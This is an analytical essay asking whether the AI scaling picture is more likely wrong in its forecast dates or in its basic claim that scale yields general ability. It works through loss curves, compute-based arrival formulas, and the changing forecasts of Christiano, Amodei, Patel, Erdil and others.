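# Is the scaling picture of AI progress more likely to be wrong in its numbers or in its basic claim?

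## The scaling picture and two ways it can be wrong

The scaling picture is the view that artificial intelligence (AI) systems become generally capable as developers train them with more computation and data, using broadly known methods. On this view, progress is also regular enough to estimate when the systems will match people. The view became a serious position around 2019 and 2020, when OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3, two programs that continue a piece of text, gained new skills mostly by getting bigger.

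The scaling picture can be wrong in its basic claim or in its numbers. If scaling does not yield general ability, the error is qualitative, and changing the numbers in the forecast would not fix it. If scaling does yield general ability, but does so five years sooner than forecast or with a hundred times more computation, the error is quantitative.

### The basic terms

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), and the counts are so large that people compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The essayist Gwern Branwen (2020), in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, put GPT-3 at 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. In December, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, and many took far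 less, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026).

In pre-training, one of the two main stages of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. Loss measures how badly the model predicts, so lower is better. Perplexity is another measure of the same thing, and its logarithm is the loss. At a perplexity of ten, roughly GPT-2's level on web text, a model is as unsure as if it faced ten equally likely continuations. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), gives the loss of several OpenAI models on a fixed test set: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce major results in mathematics. Such figures are comparable only on the same test text, and even then a change in how a model splits text into pieces can distort the comparison.

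The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the developer lets the model attempt tasks and rewards the attempts that succeed. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, pointed out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pre-training loss does not depend on this stage. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credited much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

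Loss also doesn't directly measure what most people want to know, which is what work a system can do. Time horizon comes closer. It is the length of the tasks a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. A model with a 50 percent time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

### Four claims in one

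People who reject the scaling picture seldom reject all of it, because it bundles four claims:

1. The loss claim: loss falls predictably as compute, data and model size grow.
2. The ability claim: lower loss brings broad ability.
3. The reach claim: enough scale takes systems to human level without a new kind of method.
4. The date claim: getting there takes a stated amount of scale and a stated time.

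The claims about ability and reach are qualitative, while the claim about dates is quantitative. The claim about loss is a formula whose form can be right even if its fitted exponents are inaccurate.

*The Bitter Lesson*, by the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019), is an early and much-cited statement of the reach claim. Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit computation win in the end, by a large margin. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers first built their own knowledge of the subject into their systems. This helped for a while, but progress levelled off, and simpler systems using far more computation overtook them. Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit, and he expected more computation to become available because its cost was falling exponentially.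 He did not say when any future achievement would come or how much compute it would need, so its timing could not count against the essay.

Branwen's essay of the following year offered an explanation for the ability claim. Suppose a model predicts English one character at a time. Its error is 8 bits per character if it guesses at random, about 5 if it has learned how often letters and spaces occur, and 3 or 4 if it can spell. At around 2 bits, its sentences begin to make sense. After that, larger improvements in skill reduce the error by smaller amounts. A model that always matches "she" to a woman's name beats one that picks pronouns at random by less than 0.02 bits per character, though any human reader would notice the difference. People score about 0.7 bits. Branwen argued that the remaining gap between models and people consists of everything the model still does not understand, from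 cause and effect to other people's motives, so a model that closed the gap would have to understand all of that.

Branwen's essay distinguished a strong form of the hypothesis from a weak one. On the strong form, researchers with an architecture that scales need only train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will follow. On the weak form, which Branwen attributed to DeepMind, large computation is necessary, but researchers must still find the right algorithms piece by piece, much as if they were rebuilding a mammalian brain one module at a time. Supporters of the two forms could agree about every loss curve and still disagree about the reach claim.

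Branwen also admitted that the argument from prediction had seemed too much like a magic trick. Many procedures solve intelligence in theory but need a computer larger than the universe to do it. Branwen's view changed because GPT-3 worked. Yet Branwen answered "Not that I know of" to the question of whether anyone had predicted, quantitatively, that the new skills would appear where they did. Six years later the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made the same complaint about OpenAI's loss figures, saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would arrive at which loss (quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). The ability claim has therefore never come with a usable way to convert loss into specific abilities, and that is a gap in the numbers even for people who accept the claim.

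Lower loss may well make models more capable, but the same data show that models have also improved with little change in loss. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI's loss hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while reinforcement learning and other work after pre-training made the models much better. Loss then started falling again, which Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took as evidence that pre-training still had room for improvement.

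The blogger nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, similarly broke the enthusiasts' argument into steps. nost accepted that loss would keep falling with scale, that it might fall all the way to the true randomness of text, and that a perfect predictor of text would have a large share of all human abilities. But nost doubted that models get smarter fast enough, per order of magnitude, for any of this to matter. This is formally a doubt about a rate, but a sufficiently pessimistic rate can lead to the same conclusion as a qualitative objection, and it led nost to expect that larger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not.

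In *Will scaling work?*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2023) raises the opposite doubt through an invented debate between a believer and a sceptic. The sceptic points out that models already beat people at predicting the next piece of text, and asks whether the loss curves track progress towards generality at all. If models do beat people at this, then human-level prediction was a poor marker for human-level understanding. The believer answers that larger models do better across many tests at once, and the sceptic replies that the tests mostly reward memory.

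### Where a date comes from

A forecaster who grants the first three claims can turn them into a date with one line of arithmetic. The quantity that matters is effective compute: training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms and data. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, describes the underlying idea as software efficiency, since better software lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. If effective compute grows by the same factor every year, then after *t* years it equals the present amount times that factor to the power *t*. Setting this equal to the required amount and taking logarithms gives:

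years to arrival = log(required effective compute / present effective compute) / log(yearly growth factor)

Some illustrative values, in years:

| Gap between required and present | Growth of 4× a year | Growth of 10× a year | Growth of 30× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 orders of magnitude | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 6 orders of magnitude | 10.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| 9 orders of magnitude | 14.9 | 9.0 | 6.1 |

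Because the date depends on the logarithm of the requirement, a forecaster who sets the requirement a thousand times too low is off by only three years at tenfold annual growth and five at fourfold. A mistake in the growth factor moves the date more the further away the target is, and across the bottom row it moves the date by almost nine years.

Forecasters have to guess all three inputs. The required amount is the hardest to guess, since nobody has built the system in question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure, which is to pick an anchor, typically an estimate of the brain's computational capacity, and project when available computing will match it. Patel's sceptic used a different anchor, a model that could write a scientific manuscript readers could not tell from a person's, and extrapolated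 the scaling curves to get 10³⁵ FLOP. Before picking an anchor, forecasters have to define the target. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, changing the wording of the target from machines that outperform people at every task to the full automation of labour moved the median date by 69 years, from 2047 to 2116.

Outsiders have to estimate the present amount of compute. McCandlish made the disclosure about Claude because people tended to overestimate what Anthropic's models take to train. Forecasters also need to multiply raw compute by a factor for better methods. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, estimated this factor by training small models on combinations of each year's public recipe and each year's public data from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data was equivalent to 12.0 times as much compute, and better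 model design to 3.7 times as much. If the two factors simply multiply, a 2025 training run was equivalent to a 2019 run with about 44 times as much compute. But their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, so applying the factor to a model trained with about 10²⁶ FLOP means extrapolating across seven orders of magnitude.

The multiplier also applies to the sceptic's estimate of 10³⁵ FLOP, which is nine orders of magnitude more than a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP used. The estimate assumed 2023 methods, so if methods have since become ten times more efficient, the gap is eight orders of magnitude.

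The formula treats growth, which combines larger budgets, better chips and better methods, as constant. The record gives little support for this assumption. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which merges many tests into one scale, rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) of the evaluation group METR fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

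Neither rate can be used directly in the formula, which needs the growth of effective compute. If a developer starts using compute faster, loss can fall faster over time even though the relation between loss and compute hasn't changed. A LessWrong commenter, gw (2026), proposed roughly this kind of explanation in *gw's Shortform*. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research within a few months. gw did not claim to know this, but offered it as the hypothesis to beat. If it is correct, a growth factor fitted to the slow years would be too low and one fitted to 2026 would be too high.

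### A criterion, and the case that strains it

As a working test, an error is quantitative if changing a number in the formula fixes the forecast, and qualitative if the forecaster must add a term or a mechanism.

Most errors are easy to classify as numerical or qualitative. Estimating a requirement of 10³² when the correct figure is 10³⁰ is a numerical error. Forecasting ability from pre-training loss alone is a qualitative error, because the forecast lacks a term. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, predicted the capability scores of 19 openly available reasoning models from the loss of the underlying model and the release date. The fit was close (R² = 0.90), and at a fixed loss the score still rose by 6.9 points a year. Adjusting the loss figures would not produce that rise, because it comes from improvements outside pre-training. The loss-only forecast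 is therefore qualitatively wrong, but the reach claim may still be true, depending on whether reinforcement learning counts as a new kind of method. Sutton had already listed learning by self-play among the methods that exploit computation.

The test is hardest to apply when the required scale is so large that it amounts to "never". In 2020, Branwen wondered whether models might need to grow by 100 orders of magnitude before prediction turned into intelligence, and nost drew the same contrast between one order of magnitude and a hundred. If the test is taken literally, this is a quantitative error, because a larger numerator corrects the forecast. The formula still gives a finite time, since 100 orders of magnitude take a century at tenfold growth a year.

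That date is unrealistic because it assumes that growth continues at the same rate throughout. Patel's believer estimated in 2023 that developers could scale GPT-4 up 10,000 times before the cost reached one percent of world economic output. Scaling up another 100 times at the same prices would cost as much as the entire world produces. After that, further growth could come only from cheaper chips and better methods. As those improvements run out, the yearly growth factor approaches 1, its logarithm approaches zero, and the number of years to arrival grows without limit.

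For the test to handle this case, "enough scale" in the reach claim has to mean an amount that somebody could conceivably assemble. If the required amount exceeds what even the most generous assumption about growth allows, the claim is false, and the error is qualitative even though it is expressed as a number. nost's variant supports the same qualification. If the abilities people care about appear only with the last small reduction in loss, one too small for any ordinary test set to detect, developers would see the loss fall year after year and nothing else change. The ability claim would then be false over every range that anyone could observe.

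The qualification should be narrow, because people misjudge what others will pay for. Branwen's essay quotes the physicist Edward Teller, who recalled Niels Bohr saying at a conference in March 1939 that separating the rare form of uranium would mean turning the country into a gigantic factory. When Bohr later came to Los Alamos, Teller was ready to gloat, but Bohr spoke first, saying, "You have done just that." Bohr had the physics right and a fair idea of the amount. Anyone who concluded from his estimate that it would never be done would have made a quantitative error about willingness to pay. Dismissing a gap of nine orders of magnitude as impossible to close could be the same kind of error, but dismissing a gap of a hundred orders of magnitude would not be.

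Patel's sceptic describes a case between the two. A requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP implied a need for 100,000 times as much training data as seemed to exist, and it is much easier to buy computers than human writing. If models can generate useful training data, the shortage is one more number to revise. If they can't, the sceptic sees no other way around the shortage.

### Why the date is the safer bet to fail

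On one reading of the question, the numbers are the date when scaling is predicted to reach its goal. That date can be right only if scaling does reach the goal, so whatever one thinks about AI, the date is at least as likely to be wrong as the basic claim.

Suppose a forecaster gives an 80 percent chance that the basic claim is right and, if it is, a 30 percent chance that arrival falls within three years of the stated date. The basic claim then has a 20 percent chance of being wrong. The date has a 76 percent chance of being wrong, because it is right with probability 0.8 × 0.3, or 24 percent. Each further detail in a forecast adds another way for it to be wrong. The broad claim in Branwen's *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022) was that scaling would continue to produce gains, and Branwen did not back away from it in notes from 2025. In the same notes, Branwen identified the most important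 wrong prediction as the one that large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly.

The comparison is less trivial when the two errors are defined as mutually exclusive. Of the 76 points in the example, 20 belong to worlds where scaling never reaches the target and 56 to worlds where it does, but not at the predicted time. An error only in the numbers is therefore more likely in this example, but this doesn't have to be so. With 80 percent confidence in the basic claim, the numerical error stops being the more likely one once the chance of getting the date right exceeds 75 percent; with 60 percent confidence, the threshold is 33 percent. The chance of getting the date right depends on how wide a window the forecaster allows, so widening the window from three years to fifteen can change the answer.

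Published probabilities do not always distinguish between the two ways the scaling picture can be wrong. After the staged debate, Patel gave 70 percent to the view that scaling, better algorithms and better hardware would produce artificial general intelligence by 2040, and 30 percent to the view that the sceptic was right and that language models and their close relatives would fail. These add up to 100 percent, which leaves no probability for the case where scaling works but takes until 2045, and only the numbers are wrong. Patel called the figures tentative, and the omission is easy to make, because a forecast with a deadline can fail for either reason.

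We don't yet know how large each error is, which direction it runs in, or which of the two would change decisions more. Size matters because a date that is off by eighteen months and one that is off by thirty years are both wrong. Direction matters because the consequences differ. Sarma and colleagues note that some credible forecasters expect artificial general intelligence within one to four years, and that if they are right, institutions would have to radically compress much of their preparation or be overtaken by events. An equally large error in the other direction would mean that institutions had prepared too soon.

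Not every decision depends on the date. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to keep investing in innovation whatever they believe about timelines, to adjust workforce policy as effects on the labour market appear, and to tie safety and security measures to what AI systems can already do. For such decisions, getting the date wrong by several years may do little harm. Being wrong about whether scaling yields general ability could do more harm, because the answer affects which systems and abilities a government should watch.

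## How Christiano, Amodei and others divide their doubts

In the October 2023 podcast interview *Paul Christiano*, Patel asked the AI safety researcher which part of the scaling picture was most likely to be wrong. Christiano then ran the Alignment Research Center and had previously led OpenAI's work on aligning language models with what people intend. He replied that the doubts he had raised so far were about quantity, because "it's very hard to know how far off you are", and did not make the picture qualitatively wrong. He then added a qualitative worry about the cost of training AI for long tasks, but said it could slow progress rather than stop it.

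By then he had been giving Patel numbers for a quarter of an hour, and they show in more detail where his doubts lay.

### Christiano's two factors of a half

Patel first asked when AI would be able to build a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical structure that surrounds a star and captures its energy. Christiano took this to mean capturing roughly a billion times the energy of all the sunlight that reaches Earth. He gave a 15 percent chance of such AI by 2030 and 40 percent by 2040, though he had come up with these figures six or nine months earlier and had not revisited them. He thought AI that could build a Dyson sphere would follow within a few years of AI that could do human jobs. To meet the 2030 date, AI that could do human jobs would therefore have to be built within about three or four years.

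He found it hard to name anything AI systems would be unable to do, because they were improving so fast. But they had barely begun to do very useful intellectual work, so he had no trend in such work to extend. He also thought that things generally take longer than people expect, and he felt this most strongly about a span as short as three or four years.

Patel suggested counting in model generations instead of years. He proposed two generations after GPT-4, each with ten times the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and ten times the data, and so a hundred times the compute. That makes four orders of magnitude in total, but Christiano answered for about five orders of magnitude of effective compute. Christiano gave even odds that the resulting system would be smart enough to do what people do. He then gave even odds that companies could put it to work without a great deal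 of "schlep", his word for tedious labour such as collecting data for each job and reorganising work around the system.

Multiplying the two 50 percent probabilities gives 25 percent. Christiano wanted to subtract more for a deliberate slowdown, for companies being bad at adopting the technology, and for the chance that nobody would build so large a system in three or four years. He did not calculate the combined effect, but getting from 25 percent to his 15 percent for 2030 requires multiplying by another 0.6.

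Patel asked why, if AI had even odds of being smart enough within four years, the chance was only 40 percent by 2040, after another decade of scaling and schlep. Christiano said that all the numbers were "pretty made up" and that the 40 percent probably dated from before GPT-4. He said the two halves would suggest something like 60 percent by 2040, and that he had no idea which figure he would endorse on reflection. His two answers came within ten minutes of each other and differed by twenty points, though he had not changed his mind about whether scaling works.

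Christiano mostly agreed with Patel on the basic claim. When Patel said it would be weird if a bigger model were not smarter, Christiano agreed that it was "going to get smarter". But he objected that we can't infer from this the scale at which success becomes certain, or even 50% likely.

Christiano doubted that developers could get there by enlarging GPT-4 and changing almost nothing else. He thought some size would probably be enough, but it would have to be very large, because predicting text teaches a model less as it gets stronger. He expected fairly ordinary engineering to solve this. Any scale-up of five orders of magnitude forces some changes, and he was more optimistic than people who said the field needed a new insight. He therefore accepted the claim that scaling can get there, provided that it allows for routine changes of method.

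Later in the interview he estimated the required compute in a different way. He had once compared products of evolution with human-made ones, such as leaves with solar panels and muscles with motors, and found the human versions often worse by about three orders of magnitude. If learning algorithms are three or four orders of magnitude less efficient than brains, he said, human-level AI would take something like 10²⁷ FLOP to train, which was "not so far". That is more than ten times the compute used to train most of the Claude models of 2026. Two months after the interview, the sceptic in Patel's staged debate put the requirement at 10³⁵ FLOP. By the formula for arrival dates, the two guesses are eight years apart at tenfold annual growth and thirteen at fourfold.

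### Two readings of "how far off you are"

The phrase could refer to how much models still have to improve to reach the goal, or to the size of the forecast's error.

The context suggests that Christiano was talking about distance. Shortly before, he had described people who found GPT-4 pretty smart compared with GPT-3.5 and bet that four more steps of that size would be enough. He called that "a hard call to make". He then began his answer to Patel's question by discussing how good people are at such comparisons. The transcript has a full stop after "This is just quantitatively", but he more likely said, in one sentence, that it is hard to know quantitatively how far off you are.

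The readings are linked, since a forecaster who can't measure the remaining distance can't know how wrong the date is. But they have to be studied in different ways. Scoring old forecasts shows how large past errors were. Estimating the remaining distance requires a measure that rises steadily with the ability to do real work, and Christiano did not think anyone had a good one.

One measure Christiano discussed was the economic value that AI systems produce. Once AI is doing some jobs, predicting which ones it will do next is easier than using one's impression of a chatbot to predict the automation of all research. Patel objected that if chimpanzees gradually became smarter, they would be worth almost nothing to an employer until they were nearly human. Christiano doubted this, at least for domesticated chimpanzees doing their best to be useful. But he granted that the measure was rough and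 would come late, since he expected to be a year or two from "the end of days" by the time it showed a clean trend.

Christiano was uncertain, but he sympathised more with people who asked how it could fail to happen in three years than with people who ruled it out for eight. He thought he might give a higher probability than Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to something extreme happening in the following year, because Amodei's probability seemed to him concentrated around a particular date, while he spread his own more evenly.

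### Amodei's remaining ten percent

In *Dario Amodei*, a February 2026 interview, Patel asked why Amodei thought his goal, a "country of geniuses in a data center", was one year away and not ten. The phrase means AI with the intellectual ability of Nobel Prize winners that can also use the software people use at work. Amodei made a weaker claim and a stronger one.

He gave 90 percent odds to the weaker claim, that this would happen within ten years. He assigned about five of the remaining ten points to world events that could delay everything by a decade, such as turmoil at several AI companies or an invasion of Taiwan in which missiles destroyed the chip factories. He assigned the other five to doubts about tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel. He had almost no doubt about verifiable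 tasks such as coding, apart from the risk from world events.

The stronger claim was that it would take one to three years. He called this a hunch, and "more like a 50/50 thing". Putting the two claims together gives a rough division of his doubts about the three-year date:

| Outcome | Probability | Error in a forecast of three years |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival within three years | 50% | None |
| Arrival in years four to ten | 40% | Quantitative |
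| World events delay arrival beyond ten years | 5% | Quantitative |
| Hard-to-verify tasks hold out | 5% | Qualitative |

On these figures, the three-year forecast is nine times as likely to fail because its numbers are wrong as because its basic claim is wrong. For the ten-year forecast the two kinds of failure are equally likely, because the extra time removes most of the risk in the numbers but none of the risk in the basic claim. The figures are loose, though. Later in the same interview Amodei put the ten-year chance at "99%, 95%", which implies a lower total chance of failure.

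The qualitative failure, given a five percent chance, would also be mild. Patel suggested that anyone who emphasises verification must doubt that the models generalise, since people improve at both verifiable and unverifiable tasks. Amodei answered that he already saw substantial generalisation from verifiable tasks to others. If he was wrong, he expected AI to master the verifiable tasks and many of the rest, but not all of them. Such a model would fall short of the reach claim but still do an enormous amount of work.

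Amodei's version of the basic claim is broad, which makes it harder to refute. He argued in a 2017 document, *The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis*, that clever techniques matter little and only about seven things matter much. These include raw compute, the quantity and breadth of data, the length of training, and a training objective that can keep scaling. Text prediction and reinforcement learning are both such objectives, so on his account a shift from one to the other is consistent with the hypothesis.

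Amodei was least certain about how quickly the economy would adopt the technology. Once the geniuses exist, he thought, trillions of dollars in revenue could take one or two years to arrive, or at a stretch five. The difference matters a great deal to Anthropic, which has to reserve data centres a year or two ahead. Its revenue had been growing tenfold a year and was running at about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026, so the same growth would bring it to $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. If Anthropic bought enough compute for that level of revenue and only $800 billion came in, Amodei said, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. The company could therefore be right about the basic claim and still be ruined by a one-year error in timing, though some government decisions may hold up even if the date is wrong by several years.

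Amodei also told Patel in 2023 to expect, in about three years, systems that were hard to tell from a well-educated person over an hour's conversation. Patel agreed in 2026 that this had come true, but was unsatisfied because he had wrongly assumed that such a system could automate large parts of white-collar work. In 2023, Christiano had allowed for this kind of gap between a milestone and its economic effect with his factor for schlep.

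Amodei attributed the gap partly to slow adoption, because large firms need legal approval, security checks and budget decisions. Patel called this explanation "cope". He said companies hire people all the time, even though a new employee is harder to bring in than an AI that can read the firm's whole message archive in minutes. If Patel is right, some of what forecasters attribute to slow adoption is a lack of ability in the AI. Adding a few years for adoption would then be the wrong correction, because the system still couldn't do the job after those years.

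### Scaling that continues and scaling that suffices

Sarma and colleagues split the question "will scaling work?" in two, asking whether more compute will keep bringing gains and whether the resulting abilities are enough for general intelligence. Members of the camp they call "continuation and sufficiency" point out that scaling laws have held over several orders of magnitude, and see no principled reason for them to fail at any particular scale. The opposing camp is "plateau and insufficiency".

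The second label covers people with quite different doubts. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, as Sarma and colleagues summarise him, holds that language models lack a model of the world and the capacity to plan. He doubts that scaling is enough, and that doubt would stand even if loss kept falling. Patel gave the sceptic 30 percent in 2023 mostly because he was unsure whether scaling could continue. In his essay that year, he thought it "pretty clear" that some amount of scaling would be enough. A model that reached the lowest loss on the scaling curves, he thought, could automate most intellectual work. But he shared his sceptic's worry about the shortage of training data, and feared that AI, like fusion power and flying cars, would prove possible in theory but intractable in practice.

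Sarma and colleagues give typical dates of the late 2020s to early 2030s for people who think scaling suffices, and the 2050s or later for those who think deep learning has fundamental limits. Individuals don't always fit this pattern. LeCun said in 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", with a long tail of later dates. The researcher Ege Erdil, who reasoned largely in orders of magnitude of compute, gave 2045. Someone who rejects the basic claim can expect AI sooner than someone who mostly accepts it, if they also expect researchers to find the missing method quickly.

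Both camps expect further gains on benchmarks, so falling loss will not settle the question. Sarma and colleagues would check whether models from training runs costing $10 billion or more can handle unfamiliar tasks, causal reasoning and long, multi-step problems. Researchers have not yet agreed on how to tell real generalisation on such tasks from skilful interpolation between training examples.

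### Erdil, Kokotajlo and the feedback loop

Erdil's 2045 date, which he gave in a 2025 interview with Patel, was for a system that can do literally everything a remote worker can do. Tamay Besiroglu, who had worked with him on forecasts at Epoch AI, was interviewed alongside him, and his date was about five years earlier.

Besiroglu explained their long timelines. Over ten years, training compute had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude, and AI had gained about three major competences: playing games, using language, and reasoning in code and mathematics. He suggested that matching people might also need coherence over long periods, independent action, and a full grasp of images and sound. At the old rate of one competence for every three orders of magnitude, those three would take nine more. He thought compute could grow by only three or four more orders of magnitude before data centres,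 power plants and chip factories consumed a substantial share of world output. After that, it would have to grow much more slowly.

This quantitative argument depends on a count of qualitative gaps, and the count is its weak point. If one competence is missing instead of three, the same arithmetic fits within the remaining budget. Patel asked them why independent action should be different, when turning a text predictor into a chatbot had taken about 1 percent more compute and reasoning had also required little extra compute. Besiroglu replied that such steps look easy only in hindsight, after years of work on everything they depend on.

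*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published on 27 November, is a conversation with Erdil, by then a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Patel reported that Erdil gave around a 20 percent chance, and Kokotajlo more than 50 percent, to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. In the conversation itself, Erdil said 10 to 20 percent over three years.

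Erdil traced the difference to one idea, the software-only singularity. In this scenario, the supply of chips and of data not generated by AI stays fixed, but better AI systems find ways to use those resources more efficiently, which yields still better AI systems, and so on. If the loop continues through many orders of magnitude before it stops, the world might get ten years of progress in six months. Kokotajlo thought AI was slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that progress would then probably speed up a lot. Erdil thought the evidence was too weak to justify high confidence in such a loop.

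Ten years of progress in six months is a twentyfold increase in pace. A gap that would take six years to close at the old rate would then close in under four months. No constant growth factor fitted to past years would predict this, so a forecaster who left out the loop would have to add a mechanism to the formula. Under the working test for the two kinds of error, that mistake would be qualitative. But the mechanism changes only how soon full automation arrives, and both men expect it to arrive, with Erdil's median at 2040. The test should therefore be amended slightly so that a missing mechanism makes an error qualitative only if it affects what scaling can produce. If it affects only the pace, the error is quantitative, though it may be far larger than a wrong exponent would cause.

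Erdil did come to expect one of their markers sooner. In 2025 Besiroglu said he would substantially change his view if an AI could download an unfamiliar new video game and play it through to the end, and Erdil gave the same task as an example of how far away general skill was. In November 2026 Erdil expected AI to be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online game shop, within about a year. His date had meanwhile moved from about 2045 to 2040, but the two dates are for different targets. The earlier target excluded physical work, while the later one, full automation, may include it. If it does, his forecast shifted by more than five years.

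### Who moved on the claim and who moved on the date

Amodei changed his mind the most about the basic claim, and he did so before 2026. When he first saw scaling work in 2019, he thought it had perhaps a 50 percent chance of leading where he hoped. By February 2026 he put the chance at 90 percent, and said the pace of progress had matched his expectations to within a year or two.

Early in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By 13 November, when he published *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expected AI to equal the best human AI researchers in a couple of years, and possibly a couple of months. He expected it to match the best experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. The speed of AI's advance in mathematics had impressed him, and he argued that AI research suits machines even better, because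 laboratories care much more about whether a new training recipe works than about why. He thought a system with enormous persistence and knowledge of neighbouring fields could try thousands of recipes.

Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still described existing systems as worse than humans at almost everything and lacking basic learning abilities. He said OpenAI's GPT-6 could solve famous mathematical problems but could not be his video editor. Christiano's two probabilities of one half had implied a 75 percent chance that a GPT-6 would not fit directly into people's jobs. The comparison is loose, because OpenAI chose the name GPT-6 and Christiano's odds were for a stated amount of effective compute.

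Patel added a way around the gap. Narrow AI systems that do AI research would compress the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 into a single year, and the systems at the end of that year would be generally capable. This forecast doesn't depend on the strict form of the reach claim, because general AI would still arrive early if existing methods did not suffice and the automated researchers discovered a new way of learning.

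Sarma and colleagues describe a strong version of the insufficiency view that challenges the argument. On this view, current systems may be unable to reach general intelligence or to invent the systems that could. A reader named Cindy Wu raised a related objection, that machines can improve a score but much of the work in building general AI is defining scores worth improving. Patel replied in the same recording that good measures already exist, such as loss on unseen text or how fast a system masters a new video game, and that breakthroughs in learning tend to spread beyond the task that prompted them. Researchers built the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation. Its spread is good evidence that one invention can have broad effects, but weaker evidence that machines can make such inventions, because people made this one.

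Christiano's forecast moved much earlier. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview of 16 November, he gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow down. He had recently joined OpenAI's board but spoke as a private citizen. His 2023 estimate was 15 percent over a little more than six years, or about 2.4 percent a year if spread evenly. The two estimates are for different outcomes, and the older one already allowed for slowdowns, but these differences are unlikely to account for most of the gap.

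Nothing suggests that Christiano changed his mind about the basic claim. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that the world Christiano described was, "except for the timing", remarkably close to one he might have outlined in 2016. In 2023 Christiano had said that algorithms kept improving because the field kept growing, and that progress would slow once it could no longer add researchers fast enough. In his 2026 account, progress still depended on research labour, but that labour no longer depended on people, and his main short-term worry was that automation would rapidly increase it.

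The forecasts compare as follows:

| Person | Earlier view | View in 2026 | What moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | 50% that scaling gets there (2019) | 90% within ten years | The basic claim |
| Christiano | 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040, for AI able to build a Dyson sphere (2023) | About one in three for superintelligence within a year, without a slowdown | The date |
| Patel | Superintelligence at least most of a decade away (early 2026) | Superintelligence by 2030 | The date, by a new route |
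| Erdil | All remote work around 2045 (2025) | Median of 2040 for full automation | The date |

Todd (2026) found the same pattern in his own forecasts. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* revisits an article he published in March 2025. The article's core claim was that four drivers of progress, including pre-training and reinforcement learning, would keep working through 2028, and so far they had. But the abilities he had projected for the end of 2026 were too modest. Todd was assessing his own work, but he had little reason to invent errors in it.

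Together, these cases are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they come from a small circle of people who talk to one another, several of them on the same podcast. The November revisions also had a common prompt, METR's report on the pace of research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, described many people, including Christiano and Patel, as rethinking their dates after it. If the report misjudged the pace, several of the new dates could be wrong together. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, noted that Christiano still took care to stress how uncertain the timing was.

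## Loss curves whose form held while their numbers changed

Nobody can score most of those forecasts yet. Loss curves are easier to check, because a developer can train the next model and see whether its loss falls on the curve. Researchers have done this since 2020 and have had to change the numbers more than once.

### The power laws of 2020

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. The team worked at OpenAI and included Dario Amodei. The training text ran from 22 million to 23 billion tokens, which are the words and word fragments a model reads. They found that loss *L* followed a power law in the number of parameters *N*, the number of tokens *D* and the training compute *C*:

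L(N) = (N₀ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (D₀ / D)^0.095

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

N₀, D₀ and C₀ are fitted constants. Each formula holds only when the other quantities are not in short supply. In a power law, multiplying the input by a given factor always changes the output by the same percentage, so doubling the parameters cuts the loss by about 5 percent whether the model is small or large. The compute trend held over eight orders of magnitude.

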